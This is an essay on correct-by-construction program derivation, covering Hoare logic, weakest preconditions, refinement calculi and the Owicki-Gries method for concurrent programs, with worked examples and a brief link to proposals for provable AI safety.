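# Why correct-by-construction program derivation never scaled in industry, and what that means for provable AI safety

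## What it means to derive a program from its specification

Program derivation is a way of writing software in which the programmer calculates a program from a precise statement of what it must do, proving it correct along the way. Each step preserves correctness, so the finished program needs no separate proof, and computer scientists call it *correct by construction*. The idea took shape in the late 1960s, and its best-known advocate was the Dutch programmer Edsger Dijkstra. Over some thirty years, a small academic community extended it from short loops to programs that run in parallel. Students learned it from textbooks, but most working programmers never used it.

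### The vocabulary, on a three-line program

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program or system must do, separate from how it does it. Division of whole numbers makes a convenient example, because everybody knows what the answer should be. Given a number x and a divisor y, the program has to find a quotient q and a remainder r. The British computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), did it by repeated subtraction:

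```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := q + 1
```

The sign := means "becomes". With x = 17 and y = 5, the pair (q, r) starts at (0, 17), passes through (1, 12) and (2, 7), and stops at (3, 2) because 2 is less than 5.

The *postcondition* states what must hold when the program ends. Here it requires that x = r + y × q and that r < y. Without the second requirement, the program's first line alone would meet the specification by always giving quotient 0 and remainder x. The *precondition* states what must hold before the program runs. Hoare assumed only that the variables are nonnegative integers.

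One run on 17 and 5 settles one case. To settle all of them at once, a proof needs an *invariant*, a statement that stays true at a given point however often the program passes it. In this loop the invariant is x = r + y × q. It held at every stage of the run above: 17 is 17 + 0, then 12 + 5, then 7 + 10, then 2 + 15. The rest of the work splits into *proof obligations*, logical statements that somebody must prove before the program counts as correct:

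1. The first line makes the invariant true. It does, since x = x + y × 0.
2. Each pass through the loop keeps it true. Taking y away from r and adding 1 to q leaves r + y × q unchanged.
3. When the loop stops, the postcondition holds. The loop stops only when y ≤ r is false, which is to say r < y, and the invariant supplies the other half.
4. The loop does stop. Each pass lowers r by y, and r never falls below zero, so the passes must run out, provided y is greater than 0.

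Hoare proved the first three in a twelve-line formal proof, which he called excessively tedious, and left the fourth outside his system. His theorem therefore also holds for y = 0, where the program subtracts zero forever. The proof is still correct because, as Hoare pointed out, the theorem covers only runs that finish. Guaranteeing that the program always finishes requires adding y > 0 to the precondition and proving the fourth obligation too.

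### Testing, verifying and deriving

The usual practice in 1969 was to write a program, try it on some examples and fix whatever went wrong. Hoare estimated that this often took more than half of a project's time. Yet the examples usually covered only a small fraction of the inputs. If x and y are 32-bit numbers, the division program has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need more than five hundred years to test them all. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) granted that testing is good at showing the presence of bugs but called it "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

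*Post-hoc verification* means proving properties of an existing program. It addresses coverage, but the verifier has to reconstruct reasoning that the programmer may never have written down, starting with the invariants. If the program has a subtle fault, the verifier may spend a long time looking for a proof that does not exist. Verification can be expensive even when it goes fairly well. Westinghouse wrote about 100,000 lines of code for the protection system of Sizewell-B, a British nuclear reactor, without a formal specification, and the regulator then decided that the code needed formal verification. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020) reports that the analysis ran from 1989 to 1993, involved more than 80 people at its peak and cost £7 million. In a review, the operator attributed much of the cost to translating the specification documents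 into formal notation by hand.

Derivation changes the order of work. Dijkstra thought that proving a finished program only added to the programmer's burden, and that proof and program should "grow hand in hand". To derive the division program this way, we start from the postcondition, with no code written. Its first half, x = r + y × q, is easy to make true by setting r to x and q to 0. Its second half, r < y, is harder, so we keep the first half as the invariant and loop until the second half holds. The loop condition is therefore y ≤ r. The loop must make progress, so r has to shrink. We can try subtracting y from r, and a line of algebra shows that q must then increase by exactly 1 to preserve the invariant. The program is now complete, every symbol in it has a reason, and the derivation has met the first three proof obligations. The fourth also requires y to be greater than zero.

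Deriving a program still takes some invention. Somebody had to decide which half of the postcondition to keep, and to subtract y rather than 1 (which would have forced q to increase by a fraction). Subtracting larger multiples of y would have led, by the same reasoning, to a faster program. A derivation also doesn't have to be formal in the logician's sense. Petrone and Petrone, in *Program Development and Documentation by Informal Transformations and Derivations*, develop a square-root program in much this style, in ordinary prose, and argue that full formality is worthwhile only when a machine can do something useful with it.

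### The problem these methods were meant to solve

In October 1968, NATO's science committee gathered about fifty specialists in Garmisch, Germany, to discuss the state of software. In Naur and Randell's conference report, *Software Engineering* (1969), one participant, McClure, complained that software always seemed to arrive late, cost more than planned and fall short of its specification. Another passed on a figure of at least 5,000 person-years for OS/360, IBM's new operating system. But Buxton said that 99 percent of computers worked tolerably well, and Kolence saw no crisis in payroll or sorting programs, only trouble in large systems. McClure himself found the situation less alarming on closer inspection.

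Haigh (2010), in *Dijkstra's Crisis*, argues that the phrase "software crisis" came into common use mainly through Dijkstra's 1972 lecture, a narrower origin than most histories give it. Of the 53 full participants at Garmisch, he counts 28 who had contributed to the programming language Algol or its close relatives, and none who managed corporate application programming. This mix of participants probably shaped the remedy. A compiler translates a programming language into machine instructions, and the language's definition gives a fairly exact account of what it must do, whereas a hospital's administrative system comes with no such account.

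Dijkstra worried about the size of programs. A blog post by egdaylight explains that if a program has N components, each free of bugs with probability p, and faults are independent, then the whole program is free of bugs with probability p to the power N. If each component has a 99 percent chance of being free of bugs, a program with a hundred components has about a 37 percent chance, and one with a thousand has roughly a 1 in 23,000 chance. Testing each part a little harder does not make a large program reliable, so Dijkstra wanted to use the program's structure to reason about the whole.

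He also expected the change to make software cheaper, because programmers would stop spending their time on debugging. In the 1972 lecture he predicted that, well before the end of the decade, they would build the kind of system that strained their abilities at the time with a few percent of the labour and almost no bugs. Hoare had been more guarded three years earlier. He thought the cost of errors would eventually make proof worthwhile, but that proof would not spread to nontrivial programs until much more powerful techniques appeared, and would not be easy even then.

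### From Floyd to Feijen and van Gasteren

*How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) begins its history of checkable claims in programs with a 1949 talk by Alan Turing, on a routine that computed factorials by addition alone. Turing proposed that the programmer supply assertions that a checker could confirm one at a time, together with a quantity that keeps decreasing until the machine stops. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, turned this into a general method for flowcharts, in which the programmer attaches a proposition to each arrow and proves one verification condition (also called a proof obligation) for each command. Hoare's 1969 paper adapted the method from flowcharts to program text. This vocabulary is still in use. Filliâtre, in *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)*, writes a summing loop for the modern verification tool Why3,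 with labelled lines for the precondition, the postcondition, the invariant and the decreasing quantity.

Dijkstra's *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968) asked how to get from a specification to an algorithm, whereas earlier authors had taken both as given and asked for a proof. Dijkstra's reason was that programmers usually have to produce the algorithm anyway. In his example, one process put items into a buffer while another took them out. The requirement was n ≥ 0, where n is the number of items in the buffer. Simple algebra showed that adding an item could never break this requirement and that removing one would break it exactly when n was 0, so the program had to postpone removals only when the buffer was empty. Dijkstra reported that his group had used this kind of reasoning to design a whole multiprogramming system, one that runs several programs at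 once. He also admitted that, to several early readers, the final version of the example still seemed to come out of a magician's box.

Programmers found Hoare's rules difficult to use in practice, according to *Correct by construction* (2018), and Dijkstra looked for something better. In *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, Dijkstra (1975) introduced a small notation in which a condition before each group of statements determines when the machine may run it. He also introduced a calculus based on the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition under which a program is sure to end with a given postcondition true. He presented the calculus as a set of rules rather than an algorithm. Programmers still had to invent an invariant for each loop, and he did not suggest that all programs should be developed this way.

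Others extended this work. In 1976 Susan Owicki and David Gries published a proof method for programs whose parts run at the same time. It requires interference freedom, which means that no action of one process makes an assertion in another process's proof false. Ralph-Johan Back's 1978 thesis formalized *refinement*, which means replacing a specification or program with one that satisfies every requirement the original satisfied. Gries's textbook *The Science of Programming* (1981) brought Dijkstra's calculus into the classroom. In the late 1980s Carroll Morgan, Joseph Morris and Back developed refinement calculi, collections of laws for turning a specification into code one small replacement at a time. *On a Method of Multiprogramming* (1999), by Wim Feijen and Netty van Gasteren, used the theory of Owicki and Gries to derive parallel programs, though its inventors had meant it for checking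 them.

### What "never scaled" claims

The revolution Dijkstra forecast did not happen in the 1970s or in the decades after, but only in the limited sense that industry did not adopt derivation by hand as an ordinary way of producing software.

The claim that program derivation never scaled in industry is compatible with the success of other formal methods, which use mathematically precise notation to specify systems and reason about them. In the 1980s, IBM and Oxford University used one such notation, Z, to specify parts of CICS, a transaction-processing system of more than half a million lines that banks and retailers relied on. Jones and Thomas describe strong evidence that the work exposed errors earlier, and the partners won a Queen's Award for it in 1992. But CICS does not count against the claim, because specifying a system mathematically is different from calculating its code from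 the specification. The use of Z also faded at the IBM laboratory, where several of the participants found little trace of it when they met again in 2011.

The claim also leaves open whether derivation *could* handle large programs. Dijkstra knew that this was the weak point. In his *Notes on Structured Programming* he named the difference in scale between demonstration programs and real ones as a major source of difficulty, and he later tried to measure it. *Formal Techniques and Sizeable Programs* describes how he derived a recognizer for simple arithmetic expressions, which came to four procedures and about 39 lines. The document that derived them took several weeks of hard work and ran to 19 typed pages, nearly 11 of which dealt with the grammar of the expressions rather than the programs. He was not discouraged, since his essays on programs had always been about ten times as long as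 the code. He expected that a team struggling with 100,000 lines would, with more formal techniques, end up with 10,000 lines of program and 100,000 of documentation. He called this a conjecture, and a 39-line example is thin support for it. Still, a method can fail to spread for reasons that have little to do with program length, such as who has the training or who bears the consequences of errors.

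The question has come back because some researchers now want mathematical guarantees for AI systems. One family of proposals, guaranteed safe AI, would have a verifier check an AI's behaviour against a safety specification, relative to a mathematical model of the world. Critics answer that computer scientists already tried this with ordinary software, where it ought to have been easier, and that industry mostly didn't adopt it. Koen Holtman and Adam Shimi, two AI alignment researchers, debated the precedent in 2021. How much weight it deserves depends on what held derivation back. Machines that write proofs may remove the obstacle if it was the skilled labour of writing them, but AI makes the problem worse if the obstacle was the difficulty of saying exactly what a system should do.

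## Deriving sequential programs with weakest preconditions and refinement laws

Deriving the division program took one line of algebra because its loop had a single path through it. A program with branches, or with two variables moving toward each other, needs a more reliable way to work out what each command requires. Dijkstra's 1975 calculus provides this for sequential programs, which carry out one command at a time. The refinement calculi of the 1980s put the same calculations into a notation that mixes specifications with code.

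### Working backwards from the postcondition

For a command S and a condition R, the *weakest precondition* wp(S, R) describes exactly the starting states from which S is certain to finish with R true. In *Notes on Program Semantics and Derivation*, Cunningham (2006) relates this to Hoare's way of stating correctness. S meets a specification with precondition Q and postcondition R exactly when Q implies wp(S, R). To prove a program correct, we calculate wp(S, R), which contains no program text, and check that Q implies it. Because S must finish, a program that subtracts zero forever no longer passes.

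Dijkstra gave a rule for each kind of command. For an assignment, wp(x := E, R) is R with E written in place of x. If x := x − 1 has to end with x ≥ 0, then x − 1 ≥ 0 must hold beforehand, so x must be at least 1. For two commands in sequence, wp(S1; S2, R) = wp(S1, wp(S2, R)), so we work out what must hold before the last command and make that the goal of the command before it.

A guarded choice has this form:

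```
if B1 → S1  ▯  B2 → S2 fi
```

The machine picks any branch whose guard (the condition before the arrow) is true, and it aborts if neither is. The weakest precondition for R is therefore

(B1 or B2) and (B1 ⇒ wp(S1, R)) and (B2 ⇒ wp(S2, R)).

This rule also helps to find the guards. Suppose m must end up as the larger of x and y, so R requires m to equal one of them and to be at least as large as both. We can try m := x. Substituting x for m in R and simplifying leaves x ≥ y, so that is the guard for this assignment. A choice with only this branch would abort whenever x is smaller than y, so we add m := y, and the same calculation gives the guard y ≥ x.

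When x equals y, both guards are true and the machine may take either branch. Dijkstra had to overcome some mental resistance to this because he was used to unreliable hardware, where a program that behaved differently from run to run usually meant the machine was broken. Weakest preconditions still work for such programs because they describe only what is guaranteed. In Cunningham's example of a coin toss, no starting state guarantees heads and none guarantees tails, but every starting state guarantees that the result is one or the other.

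The loop do B → S od repeats S until B is false. Its exact weakest precondition for a postcondition R is defined using an infinite sequence of conditions. H₀ means that R is true and B is false, so the loop stops at once with the right result. For k > 0, Hₖ means that either H₀ holds, or B holds and S is certain to lead to a state satisfying Hₖ₋₁. The loop's weakest precondition is that Hₖ holds for some k.

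Hardly anybody calculates that. Programmers instead use a theorem that Dijkstra stated alongside it, which needs an invariant P and an integer expression t, called the *bound*. Suppose that whenever P and B are both true, t is at least zero, and S preserves P and lowers t by at least 1. Then a loop that starts with P true will stop, with P true and B false.

A failed attempt to apply the theorem can show what a program is missing. In the same paper Dijkstra derived Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers x and y. His first loop subtracted y from x as long as x > y. It preserved the invariant but guaranteed only x ≤ y when it stopped, and he needed x = y. The remaining case, y > x, led him to add a second guarded command that subtracts x from y.

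### The integer square root, derived in full

Given a whole number n ≥ 0, we want the largest whole number a whose square does not exceed n. The postcondition is a² ≤ n and (a + 1)² > n. For n = 10 the answer is 3, since 9 ≤ 10 < 16.

The two halves of the postcondition are hard to satisfy together because both depend on a. So we replace a + 1 in the second half with a new variable b, which gives the invariant a² ≤ n < b², where a and b are non-negative integers. Setting a = 0 and b = n + 1 establishes the invariant. When b = a + 1, the invariant implies the postcondition, so the loop should run while b ≠ a + 1. The loop makes progress by bringing a and b closer together, which suggests b − a as the bound.

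The loop body has to raise a or lower b. Let d be some number strictly between them. There is one, because a < b and b ≠ a + 1. For the assignment a := d, the weakest precondition of the invariant is d² ≤ n < b². The invariant already supplies n < b², and what remains, d² ≤ n, is the guard. For b := d the same calculation leaves d² > n. The program is

```
a, b := 0, n + 1;
do b ≠ a + 1 →
    d := (a + b) div 2;
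    if d² ≤ n → a := d
    ▯  d² > n → b := d
    fi
od
```

where div is division that drops the remainder. The proof settles the two tests and which assignment goes with which. It does not settle the midpoint, because any d strictly between a and b would be correct. Choosing d = a + 1 would find the square root of a million in about a thousand passes, and the midpoint takes about twenty. The programmer has to know that halving is fast.

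With n = 10 the run goes as follows.

| (a, b) | b − a | d | d² | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 11) | 11 | 5 | 25 | b := 5 |
| (0, 5) | 5 | 2 | 4 | a := 2 |
| (2, 5) | 3 | 3 | 9 | a := 3 |
| (3, 5) | 2 | 4 | 16 | b := 4 |
| (3, 4) | 1 | – | – | the loop stops |

A complete proof has nine obligations:

1. The first line establishes the invariant, since n ≥ 0 implies 0² ≤ n < (n + 1)².
2. The invariant together with b = a + 1 implies the postcondition.
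3. The bound b − a is never negative, since a² < b² implies a < b.
4. The midpoint lies strictly between a and b while the loop runs.
5. At least one of the two guards is always true.
6. When d² ≤ n, the assignment a := d preserves the invariant.
7. When d² > n, the assignment b := d preserves it.
8. The assignment a := d lowers b − a.
9. The assignment b := d lowers b − a.

Each obligation takes a line or two of school algebra to prove. But the division program had only four obligations, and this program is only a few lines longer. Every extra branch in a loop adds at least two more obligations, one for the invariant and one for the bound.

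### The same program by refinement laws

During this derivation, the unfinished parts of the program existed only in the surrounding prose. *On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988), a collection of papers from Oxford, puts them in the program itself by adding one construct to Dijkstra's language, the *specification statement* w:[pre, post]. If pre holds, this statement must finish with post true and change only the variables listed in w. For example, x:[true, x = y] has the same meaning as x := y, whereas x, y:[true, x = y] also permits changing y to match x, or setting both to some third value.

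A computer cannot run a specification statement, but the statement has a weakest precondition like any other command. For a goal R, that precondition is that pre holds and that post implies R for all values of the variables in w. If post mentions initial values, as in "x is smaller than x₀", the current values replace them.

Program Q refines program P, written P ⊑ Q, when wp(P, R) implies wp(Q, R) for every postcondition R, so Q can be used wherever P could. Morgan and colleagues give the example of a program that halves x if 2 divides it or divides x by 3 if 3 divides it. From 6 it may produce 3 or 2, and from 7 it aborts. An ordinary if-then-else that halves even numbers and divides all others by 3, dropping the remainder, refines this program. From 6 it always produces 3, which the first program allowed, and from 7 it terminates, which the first program did not guarantee.

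Calculating weakest preconditions at every step would be tedious, so the calculus has laws that are proved once from the definitions. In the earlier square root example, we write I for a² ≤ n < b² and start from a:[n ≥ 0, a² ≤ n < (a + 1)²].

| Law | Result | What we have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce local variable b; strengthen postcondition | a, b:[n ≥ 0, I and b = a + 1] | the new postcondition implies the old one |
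| Sequential composition | a, b:[n ≥ 0, I]; a, b:[I, I and b = a + 1] | neither I nor the postcondition refers to initial values |
| Assignment, for the first part | a, b := 0, n + 1 | n ≥ 0 implies I with these values |
| Iteration, for the second part | do b ≠ a + 1 → a, b:[I and b ≠ a + 1, I and 0 ≤ b − a < b₀ − a₀] od | nothing |
| Introduce local variable d; sequential composition (general form), for the loop body | d:[I and b ≠ a + 1, a < d < b]; a, b:[I and a < d < b, I and 0 ≤ b − a < b₀ − a₀] | the first part leaves a and b alone |
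| Assignment, for the choice of d | d := (a + b) div 2 | the midpoint lies strictly between a and b |
| Alternation; restrict change | if d² ≤ n → a:[…] ▯ d² > n → b:[…] fi | one guard is always true |
| Assignment, twice | a := d and b := d | I survives and the bound falls but stays above zero |

The right-hand column contains the same nine obligations as before, so the notation organises the proof work without removing any of it. After the fourth line, for instance, the program is part code and part specification, and it has an exact meaning. Refining one part always refines the whole program, so somebody else could take over the loop body knowing only its specification. Morgan's *Programming from Specifications* describes specifications as contracts between a client and a programmer, who becomes a client in turn when handing pieces on to subordinates.

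The iteration law requires no checks because the calculus allows impossible specifications. A bad choice of invariant or bound leads to a loop body specification that no code can satisfy, and the derivation cannot continue from there. Specifications like this are called *miracles*. The extreme example is [true, false], which requires the program to finish in a state where false is true. It refines every program but cannot be implemented in code. Morgan and colleagues compare miracles to negative numbers, which simplify arithmetic even though nobody can take three pebbles from two. More realistically, a programmer who needs x = 0 might decide to finish with x := y. The remaining specification is then x:[true, y = 0], which requires making y zero while changing only x. This cannot produce a wrong program, but the programmer may continue for some time before noticing the problem.

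A derivation is also a record of decisions. Morgan and colleagues warn against keeping the finished code as "the only relic of our development", and say that in industrial practice the record should include who took each step. This would help with later corrections, provided somebody maintained the derivation along with the code.

### Changing the data as well as the commands

Specifications are clearest when they use mathematical objects such as sets, but machines store arrays. *Data refinement* replaces abstract variables with concrete ones throughout a program, using a *coupling invariant* that defines how the concrete variables represent the abstract ones.

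Suppose a program keeps a set s of numbers. We represent s by an array c and a counter k, with the coupling invariant s = {c[0], …, c[k−1]}. An array beginning 7, 3 with k = 2 represents the set {3, 7}, and so does an array beginning 3, 7, 3 with k = 3.

Each operation on s now needs a counterpart on c and k, and a proof that if the coupling invariant holds before both operations, it holds after both. Adding x to the set becomes storing x in c[k] and raising k by 1. This preserves the invariant because s with x added equals {c[0], …, c[k−1], x}. Testing membership becomes a search through the first k entries, using a loop with its own invariant. Removing x has to delete every copy, because 3, 7, 3 with one 3 taken out still represents {3, 7}. If the coupling invariant ruled out duplicates, removal would delete at most one entry, but adding would have to search the array first.

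Unlike a set, an array also has a fixed length, so adding an element is correct only while there is room. The original specification must therefore include a limit. If the array can hold duplicates, limiting the size of the set is not enough, because adding 3 repeatedly fills the array while the set stays the same.

Once every operation has its counterpart, s has no effect on the concrete variables, so we can delete it. Morgan calls the stage that adds the new variables augmentation and the stage that removes the old ones diminution. Four of the eight papers in the 1988 Oxford collection deal with data refinement, which suggests that much of the theory's difficulty lay there.

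### Where the effort grows

Morgan expected that applying the laws and setting out developments would become routine with practice, but wrote that finding invariants is "always a fresh challenge". Rules of thumb include keeping part of the postcondition as the invariant, as in the division program, and replacing an expression by a variable, as in the square root program. But several rules usually apply, and they lead to different algorithms. For example, keeping a² ≤ n as the invariant and raising a by 1 gives a correct square root program that is simple but slow. To reach the fast one, Morgan replaced the postcondition with a strictly stronger one, a step that Morgan admitted looks surprising and that a beginner who knows every law may not think of.

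Side conditions cause a different sort of trouble, since each is easy but there are a great many. Swierstra, in *Calculating correct programs*, notes that complex derivations on paper involve a lot of bookkeeping and that mistakes are easy to make. Even the square root derivation by Morgan and colleagues, a showpiece of about ten lines by the inventors of the method, contains a small mistake. Their law for splitting a specification into two successive parts requires that the postcondition mention no initial values, because after the split "initial" would mean the start of the second part. They say this simple form is sufficient for the example, but then apply it to the loop body, whose postcondition says that the bound must fall below its initial value. The result is still right, because the first part changes only the midpoint variable, and a more general law covers that case.

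Other side conditions come from the number system. Subtracting 1 from a natural number may not give a natural number, so Morgan introduces a special subtraction that always does. Division by zero also has a result in Morgan's calculus, an unspecified rational number. This keeps the laws simple, but in most programming languages dividing by zero stops the program with an error, so a programmer who wants to run the result has to prove at each division that the divisor is not zero.

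The gap widens on real machines, because the nine obligations above hold for mathematical integers, which have no size limit. With 32-bit integers that wrap around, the program already fails for n = 100,000. The first midpoint is 50,000, and its square, 2.5 billion, exceeds the largest such integer, 2,147,483,647. The square wraps around to a negative number, which is less than n, so the program sets a to 50,000, though the right answer is 316. The fix is to put number ranges into the specification and carry them through every step.

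Textbooks kept most such complications out. Misra (1998), in *Notes on Sequential Program Verification*, teaches the method on a language without input/output commands or procedure calls, and says that adding them is possible. It is, but each addition costs something:

- With pointers, two names can refer to the same memory cell. The assignment rule assumes that changing x leaves y alone, and if both names lead to one cell, that assumption is false. Every step then needs a proof that the cells are different. Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, made such proofs much shorter, long after the original calculi.
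- With input and output, the final state is no longer all that matters. A cash machine that debits the account and then fails to pay out may end in a perfectly acceptable state, so the specification has to cover the order of events.
- A library call is easy to fit in, since a specification statement can stand for the missing code. But somebody has to write that specification, and the library has to meet it.
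- With floating-point numbers, familiar algebra stops working. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give different results. Morgan's first example of a specification asks for a y with y² = x over the real numbers. No floating-point number has a square of exactly 2, so on a real machine that specification is a miracle, and the programmer has to replace it by one with an error margin.

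None of these difficulties defeats the method in principle. Together they mean that a payroll system takes more work per line than a textbook example, and much of the extra work is in describing the program's environment rather than proving things about its loops.

### What the refinement tools of the 1990s took over

In the 1990s several groups built tools to do the bookkeeping. Most were interactive, including the Refinement Calculator, which was based on the theorem prover HOL, and the University of Queensland's PRT. The user selected a piece of the program and a law, and the tool rewrote the piece, recorded the step and collected the side conditions, many of which a theorem prover could then prove. Marsh, in *Program Refinement using a Universal Law*, tried a simpler design that replaced the many laws with one and used a simple tool that worked like a compiler, and evaluated it on simple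 examples. With either design, the user still had to work out the invariant, the bound and the order of the steps.

Later systems show the same division of labour in more detail. Swierstra and João Alpuim embedded the refinement calculus in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. The user enters one command at a time, the system works out the remaining specification, and when the derivation is complete it can generate executable code. A derivation that swaps two values in memory takes seven commands and leaves two small proofs to the user. A user who gets stuck can inspect the remaining specification at any point, which is harder with a finished program that fails to verify. But Swierstra notes that deciding how to apply the laws takes creativity. The larger case studies were the binary search for an integer square root and the core of one data structure. Swierstra wrote in slides that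 the method works in practice, but added in a footnote that this depends on the definition of practice.

Marché's *Integer square root* verifies a slower square root program with Why3, a tool that generates proof obligations and passes them to automatic provers. Even for this program, the user writes the loop invariants by hand and states three lemmas about squares, such as that a larger non-negative number has a larger square. Tools for the B method, the form of refinement that industry did use, divide the work between user and tool in much the same way. Researchers have only recently tried using language models to choose which refinement laws to apply.

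The tools took over the copying and checking that had made long derivations unreliable when done by hand. They helped much less with the steps that require an idea. A programmer who could not find an invariant on paper could not find one with the tool either, and also had to learn a theorem prover.

### Deriving a program without refinement

*Refinement Calculus* (Back and von Wright, 1997) requires each step of a derivation to preserve the correctness of the version before it. The derivation starts with a correct specification that can't be executed and makes it more executable until all of it is code. *Programming Without Refinement* (Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues, 2018) questions whether each step must preserve correctness. Its derivations start with a program that runs but is incorrect, and make it more correct until it is fully correct.

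The method needs a measure of partial success. For a specification R, the *competence domain* of a program is the set of inputs on which it does what R requires. A deterministic program is more correct than another if its competence domain includes the other's. Three steps lead from a program that always aborts to one that computes the integer square root of n. The first program sets x to 0, which is right only for n = 0. The second counts x upwards from 0 until x² is at least n, which is right when n is a perfect square. The third also subtracts 1 from x if x² exceeds n, and is right for every n.

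Benabdelali and colleagues ran each version on 4,000 random inputs, and the share of correct answers rose from almost nothing to 10.2 percent and then to 100 percent. The 10.2 percent depends heavily on how they drew the inputs, since perfect squares make up a tenth of the numbers up to 100 but only a thousandth of those up to a million. Their word-wrapping program is a better example. Its five versions all run, and they deal in turn with copying the file, extra blanks, incoming line breaks, outgoing line breaks and overlong words.

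The theoretical argument comes from an earlier paper, *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhancements* (Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues, 2016), which points out that one program refines another exactly when it is more correct with respect to every possible specification. That is more than a derivation needs, since only one specification matters. In the paper's example, x and y are natural numbers and a program has to put x + y into x. Suppose a first version repeatedly adds 1 to x and subtracts 1 from y until y is zero. Any refinement of that version must also leave y at zero, although the specification doesn't require it. The assignment x := x + y is simpler and also satisfies the specification, but it does not refine the loop because it leaves y unchanged.

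The objection is sound but limited. The plain assignment does refine the original specification, so a programmer who went back one step would find it. Refinement only makes design decisions binding on the steps that follow, which also lets different people work on separate parts. Benabdelali and colleagues concede that their method requires fresh analysis of much of the new code at each step. They add what they call a weighty caveat, that the method is practical only when a small gain in correctness takes a small change to the program text. The method also still needs invariants. To find the competence domain of their second square root program, they first had to use invariant relations to work out what its loop computes.

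Diallo and colleagues' stronger argument is that programmers spend little of their time writing software from scratch, and that most of their work is repairing, extending and adapting existing programs. Refinement helps little with this, because it starts from a specification and most existing programs never had one. "More correct than before" describes a bug fix quite well, but it still means more correct with respect to a specification R, which somebody has to write.

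## Deriving concurrent programs with the Owicki-Gries method

The derivations so far assumed that only the program changes its variables. That assumption fails for *processes*, sequential programs that run at the same time and share memory. One process may establish x = 0 and rely on it in its next command, but another process may set x to 2 before that command runs.

Suppose x starts at 0, one process executes x := x + 1, and another executes x := x + 2. Each process is correct when run alone, and we expect the two together to leave x at 3. But a machine usually carries out such an assignment in two steps, first reading x and then storing the sum. If both processes read 0 before either stores, x ends up as 1 or 2, depending on which stores last.

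An *atomic action* is a step that no other process can interrupt. Two processes with 20 atomic actions each can interleave them in about 138 billion ways, and ten such processes in about 10¹⁹¹. A test run tries one interleaving, and the programmer usually can't choose which. Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, therefore expected testing to miss many errors. They also distrusted arguments of the form "suppose this process does that, and then the other one does this", because it is too easy to overlook a case. They made such a mistake in the same paper. For a version of the program above in which x := x + 2 is atomic and x := x + 1 is not, they gave the possible results as 2 or 3, but the correct results are 1 and 3. An update gets lost only if the first process reads 0, the second sets x to 2, and the first then stores 1.

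### The parallel rule and the four checks

The Owicki-Gries method starts by proving each process correct as if it ran alone, with an assertion before and after every atomic action. It then checks whether any action of another process can make one of these assertions false. If none can, each proof remains valid however the actions interleave.

We write {P} S {Q} for the claim that if S starts with P true and finishes, then Q is true. With ∥ for "in parallel with", the rule is

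```
if    {P1} S1 {Q1}, …, {Pn} Sn {Qn} have interference-free proofs
then  {P1 and … and Pn}  S1 ∥ … ∥ Sn  {Q1 and … and Qn}
```

The proofs are interference-free if, for every assertion A in the proof of one process and every atomic action T of another process,

{A and pre(T)} T {A}

where pre(T) is the assertion that stands before T in its own process's proof. We may assume pre(T) because T runs only when its process has reached that point.

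For the example, we make both assignments atomic. If the first process ran alone, its assertions would be x = 0 before and x = 1 after. The second process can falsify both, so we weaken them to allow for the possibility that it has already run, and do the same for the other process:

```
{x = 0}
    {x = 0 or x = 2}   x := x + 1   {x = 1 or x = 3}
 ∥  {x = 0 or x = 1}   x := x + 2   {x = 2 or x = 3}
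{x = 3}
```

Each process has two assertions, and the other process has one action that might falsify them, so there are four checks.

| Assertion to preserve | Action of the other process | x before, if A and pre(T) hold | x after |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 or x = 2 | x := x + 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x = 1 or x = 3 | x := x + 2 | 1 | 3 |
| x = 0 or x = 1 | x := x + 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 2 or x = 3 | x := x + 1 | 2 | 3 |

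In every row the new value satisfies the assertion. In the first row, A alone would allow x = 2, and adding 2 would give 4, but pre(T) rules out x = 2. At the start, x = 0 satisfies both preconditions. Both postconditions hold at the end, so x must be 3, the only value that satisfies both.

### Two identical processes

If two processes each execute x := x + 1 atomically, starting from x = 0, the result is 2. *The Proof Method of Owicki & Gries* (Hannemann and Bredereke, 2004) shows that assertions about x alone can't prove this. Both preconditions must hold when x = 0, because the program starts there. Either process can take x from 0 to 1, so both postconditions must hold when x = 1. The two postconditions together therefore can't imply x = 2. The proof fails because, when x is 1, its value doesn't show which process has run.

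The solution is to add *auxiliary variables*, which exist only for the proof. Let a and b start at 0. The first process sets a to 1 in the same atomic action that increments x, and the second does the same with b. Every assertion includes x = a + b. The first process's assertions also include a = 0 before its action and a = 1 after it, and the second's include the same for b. The second process never changes a, and it preserves x = a + b because it increases x and b together. When both have finished, a and b are 1, so x is 2.

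We can then delete a and b from the program. They occur only in assignments to auxiliary variables, so they can't have influenced x, and the specification doesn't mention them. Somebody still had to invent them, though, and this program of two short lines needed two auxiliary variables.

### How the checks multiply

Suppose there are n processes, each with k atomic actions in a row and therefore k + 1 assertions. The program has nk actions altogether, and each must preserve the k + 1 assertions in each of the other n − 1 processes. The number of interference checks is

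n(n − 1)k(k + 1).

For two processes with one action each, this gives 4 obligations. For ten processes with 20 actions each, it gives 37,800, compared with 200 for the ten sequential proofs.

Even so, this was a great improvement on the obvious alternative, which was to write a separate assertion for every combination of positions the processes can be in. By Hannemann and Bredereke's formula, that would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ conditions for the same ten processes. Prensa Nieto's (2002) doctoral thesis on checking such proofs by machine describes the number of Owicki-Gries checks as exponential in the number of processes, but the formula above gives only quadratic growth.

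Most of the checks are also trivial, because the action changes no variable in the assertion. In one example by Owicki and Gries, two processes search the even and odd positions of an array for its first positive element, and only one kind of check in each direction needs thought. But Prensa Nieto observes that people working by hand usually skip many of the simple checks, which makes mistakes more likely.

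I would expect careful bookkeeping, or a computer, to cope with 37,800 mostly trivial checks.

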